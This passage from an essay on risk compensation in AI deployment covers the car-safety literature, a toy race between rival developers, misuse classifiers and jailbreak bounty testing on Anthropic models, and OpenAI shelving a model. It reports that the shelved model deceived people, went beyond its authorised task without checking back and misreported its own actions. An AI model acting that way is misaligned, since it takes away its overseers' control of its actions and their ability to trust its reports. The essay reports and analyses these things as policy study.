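The stronger a safety feature is, therefore, the more use has to grow to cancel its benefit. But the formula holds only if the new uses are no more dangerous than the old ones, and often they are more dangerous. Suppose an army makes 100 daytime attacks, each causing one unit of harm to its own side. A device blocks 90% of the harm, so the army adds 200 night attacks, each of which would have caused five units without the device. The daytime attacks now cause 10 units in total and the night attacks 100. Total harm has risen from 100 to 110, although attacks have only tripled.

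The formula also leaves out the benefits of the extra use. Suppose each use brings a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1, so 100 uses bring a benefit of 200 and a harm of 100. If a feature blocks 90% of the harm from each use and use grows tenfold, total harm is still 100, but the total benefit rises to 2,000. Few people would call that feature a failure, unless the benefits went to one group and the harm fell on another.

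### Evidence from cars

The best-known argument about risk compensation concerns cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that US law had begun to require in new cars, such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Technical studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman argued that these studies left out how drivers would respond. In his view, drivers weigh the danger of driving fast against the time it saves, so they will drive faster if crashes become less deadly.

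He concluded that the offset was virtually complete and that the rules had not reduced road deaths. His figures over time suggested that deaths inside cars fell while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose, but his comparison of different states did not show this pattern. A complete offset required only a modest change in behaviour. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, the devices blocked about 17% of the harm, and a 20% rise in dangerous driving would cancel that.

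Later research on seat belts mostly contradicts him. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), used data on seat belt use in each US state. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts made drivers careless, more people outside cars should have died as belt use rose. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Belts did reduce total deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated.

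The offset seems larger when drivers have more to gain from taking risks. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, and found strong evidence that drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. In a trial with Munich taxis, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and observers found that drivers with the new brakes took corners more sharply. Commuters rarely think about the steering column, but taxi drivers can feel what anti-lock brakes do and earn more by finishing trips sooner.

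James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) proposed four questions for predicting whether people will compensate for a safety feature by taking more risks: whether they notice the feature, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and whether they are free to do so. For AI developers, the answer to all four is yes. A developer knows its own misuse filter in detail, earns money from wider use and usually decides for itself when to release a model. The evidence from ordinary drivers may therefore understate how much developers compensate.

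### A race between two developers

Competition gives developers another reason to take more risk when technology becomes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a mathematical model of rivals racing to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a competitor can improve its chance of winning by accepting a higher risk of an accident, which may also harm its rival. Better safety technology has two opposing effects, because it makes rushing less dangerous but also more attractive.

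A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows how either effect can be larger. Two companies each choose between a careful and a hasty release. A hasty company takes business worth 10 from a careful rival, but if both are hasty, neither gains. A disaster would cost each company 100, and a hasty release is ten times as likely to cause one as a careful one. Before counting the risk of disaster, a company is 10 better off being hasty whatever its rival does, so it will be hasty if the extra risk costs it less than 10 on average.

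| Danger of the technology | Risk from a careful release | Risk from a hasty release | Average cost of the extra risk | What both companies choose | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 20% | 18 | Careful | 4% |
| Half | 1% | 10% | 9 | Hasty | 20% |
| One twentieth | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | Hasty | 2% |

The last column adds the two companies' risks, which slightly overstates the chance of a disaster. Halving the danger makes a disaster five times as likely, because both companies stop being careful. A smaller improvement, such as cutting the danger by a quarter, lowers the combined risk to 3%, because the extra risk from haste still means an expected loss of more than 10 and both companies stay careful. Once both are hasty, safety technology must cut the danger more than tenfold to bring the combined risk below its original level. Both companies are also worse off in the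 middle row than in the first, since each bears more risk and neither has gained any business.

The companies would keep the benefit of the safer technology if a binding rule made them both stay careful. Halving the danger would then cut the combined risk from 4% to 2%. Making them pay for harm to other people would also work. If a disaster cost each company 200 instead of 100, the extra risk in the middle row would cost 18, and both would choose to be careful.

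Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls this a "Race to the Top". In the invented race, this effect would reduce the gain from haste. If that gain fell from 10 to 5, both companies would stay careful when the danger halved. But Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

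### From Mythos to Fable

In Anthropic's 2026 releases, a safety feature led to much wider use. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in important software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

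Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it said it eventually wanted all its users to have models of this class. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, so the safeguards were meant from the beginning to make wider use possible.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that about 50 partners in the restricted programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this release with the company's position in the spring, when it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

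Fable 5 has separate classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable model answers instead, and the system notifies the user. Anthropic released the same underlying model to its existing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The classifiers are therefore the main difference between the public model and the one reserved for a few vetted organisations.

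In more than 1,000 hours of testing for Anthropic, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepts that preventing all such methods is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch the attackers first. These results show that the filters are hard to defeat, but the tests did not measure the share of real harm the filters block, which is needed for the formula.

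An invented example shows how high that share might have to be. Suppose a restricted programme without filters handles 10,000 sessions, one of them malicious. A general release brings 10 million sessions, and because nobody has checked the users, one in 1,000 is malicious, or 10,000 in total. A filter that stops 99% of these still lets 100 through. It would have to stop 99.99% to keep the number at one.

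The release may still have done more good than harm. Nearly 10 million of those sessions are harmless, and some repair software or help with medical research. Attackers could also have done part of the damage with other models. In April, Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety. If it was right, keeping its own model from the public would have prevented harm only for a while.

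To launch the model quickly, Anthropic also set the filters cautiously, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests from honest users. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so scientists bore a much heavier burden than the average user.

In November the same concern about filters had the opposite effect, delaying the release of new models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

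Some news reports confused this pause with a separate decision about training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

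In both the releases and the pause, Anthropic followed the same rule, which is to release a powerful model to everyone once it judges the filters good enough. This rule can prevent a dangerous release, but it also makes each improvement in the filters a reason to release more. It limits the harm from each use without limiting the number of uses, so total harm could grow even if every model met the standard. Amodei's statement implies that the standard should rise as models become more capable, which would offset part of this growth.

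How much extra use the filters caused depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have kept Fable 5 from the public, the filters made the release possible, along with its harms and benefits. If it would have released the model anyway because of competition, the filters reduced harm without adding any use. Anthropic's statements suggest it would have kept the model from the public, but a company's account of what it would have done under pressure is weak evidence.

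### A test that stopped a release

Safety procedures can reduce use, as OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring and security. In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

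OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, not its hacking ability. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting its own actions.

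Unlike a filter, a test measures danger without reducing it, so passing one creates no safety gain for riskier use to offset. A pass can still lead to wider use by making the developer and its customers more confident, and that confidence is misplaced if the test missed a fault. A failed test can only reduce use or leave it unchanged.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the test mainly delayed the use of such a model. The delay was still valuable if OpenAI corrected the faults in the meantime. One cancelled release can't show how strict the tests usually are. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many models OpenAI tested, how many failed and whether it released any that failed.

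Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The invented race supports this argument, because a company that acts alone may lose business to a less cautious rival and be less willing to hold back next time. Caution may not always be costly, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after it announced its training delay. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, especially less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

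Amodei wants legal limits that apply to every developer. He proposes, among other things, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Better safeguards would not shorten the wait, so developers could not use a safety gain to start on the next model sooner. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily, but that will not limit its rivals.

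### Safety language and military standards

In risk compensation, people use up a real safety gain by taking more risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a different danger, in which talk of safety makes risky use look acceptable although the system may be no safer. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the research organisation AI Now Institute, call this practice "safety revisionism".

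Khlaaf and Myers West first ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, helped develop modern risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody has made such a decision for AI, so the companies that sell it have set their own limits.

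Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that AI developers have changed the meaning of established terms. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular setting. They complain that AI companies apply the term to general claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the words or giving a numerical limit. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. An official who sees the term "safety case" may assume that an AI system has met the traditional engineering standard, and approve it for military use.

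The traditional standards are demanding. Engineers rate a protective system by how often it fails when someone needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

The last column equals 1 / (1 − s), so it also shows how many times use would have to multiply to cancel the protection. A misuse filter that stopped 90% of attacks would barely reach level 1. Even this overstates the filter's protection, because attackers can rephrase their requests, whereas nobody is trying to defeat a pressure valve.

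Khlaaf and Myers West think that the supposed arms race with China makes the problem worse, because it lets supporters argue that delay is more dangerous than an unreliable system. They reply that an unreliable system is itself a military weakness, since an enemy can exploit its faults. The history of IFF supports them, as the *Gettysburg*'s faulty equipment endangered American pilots even though the Houthis did nothing to exploit it.

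The comparison of definitions is convincing, but it does not by itself show that the new language caused an armed force to accept a lower standard. Armies have often accepted unreliable equipment when they were in a hurry. American crews, for example, flew over Vietnam with a missile that worked less than a tenth of the time, long before AI safety frameworks existed. Stronger evidence would be a case in which officials waived a particular requirement because they were satisfied with a developer's general safety tests.

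Developers have a partial answer. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on how people build and govern it, and that stopping its development would be neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this arms-race reasoning. But Amodei also asks for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, which would take some decisions away from companies like his. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access to its models similar to what its own employees have.

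A developer can also point out that a general model has no single job, so a safety case for one job would miss most of the ways people might misuse it. General tests for dangerous abilities are useful for deciding whether to release such a model to the public, but much less useful for deciding whether an air defence crew should rely on it. To decide that, an armed force would have to set a limit on how often the model may mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, then test it under the conditions in which the crew would use it.
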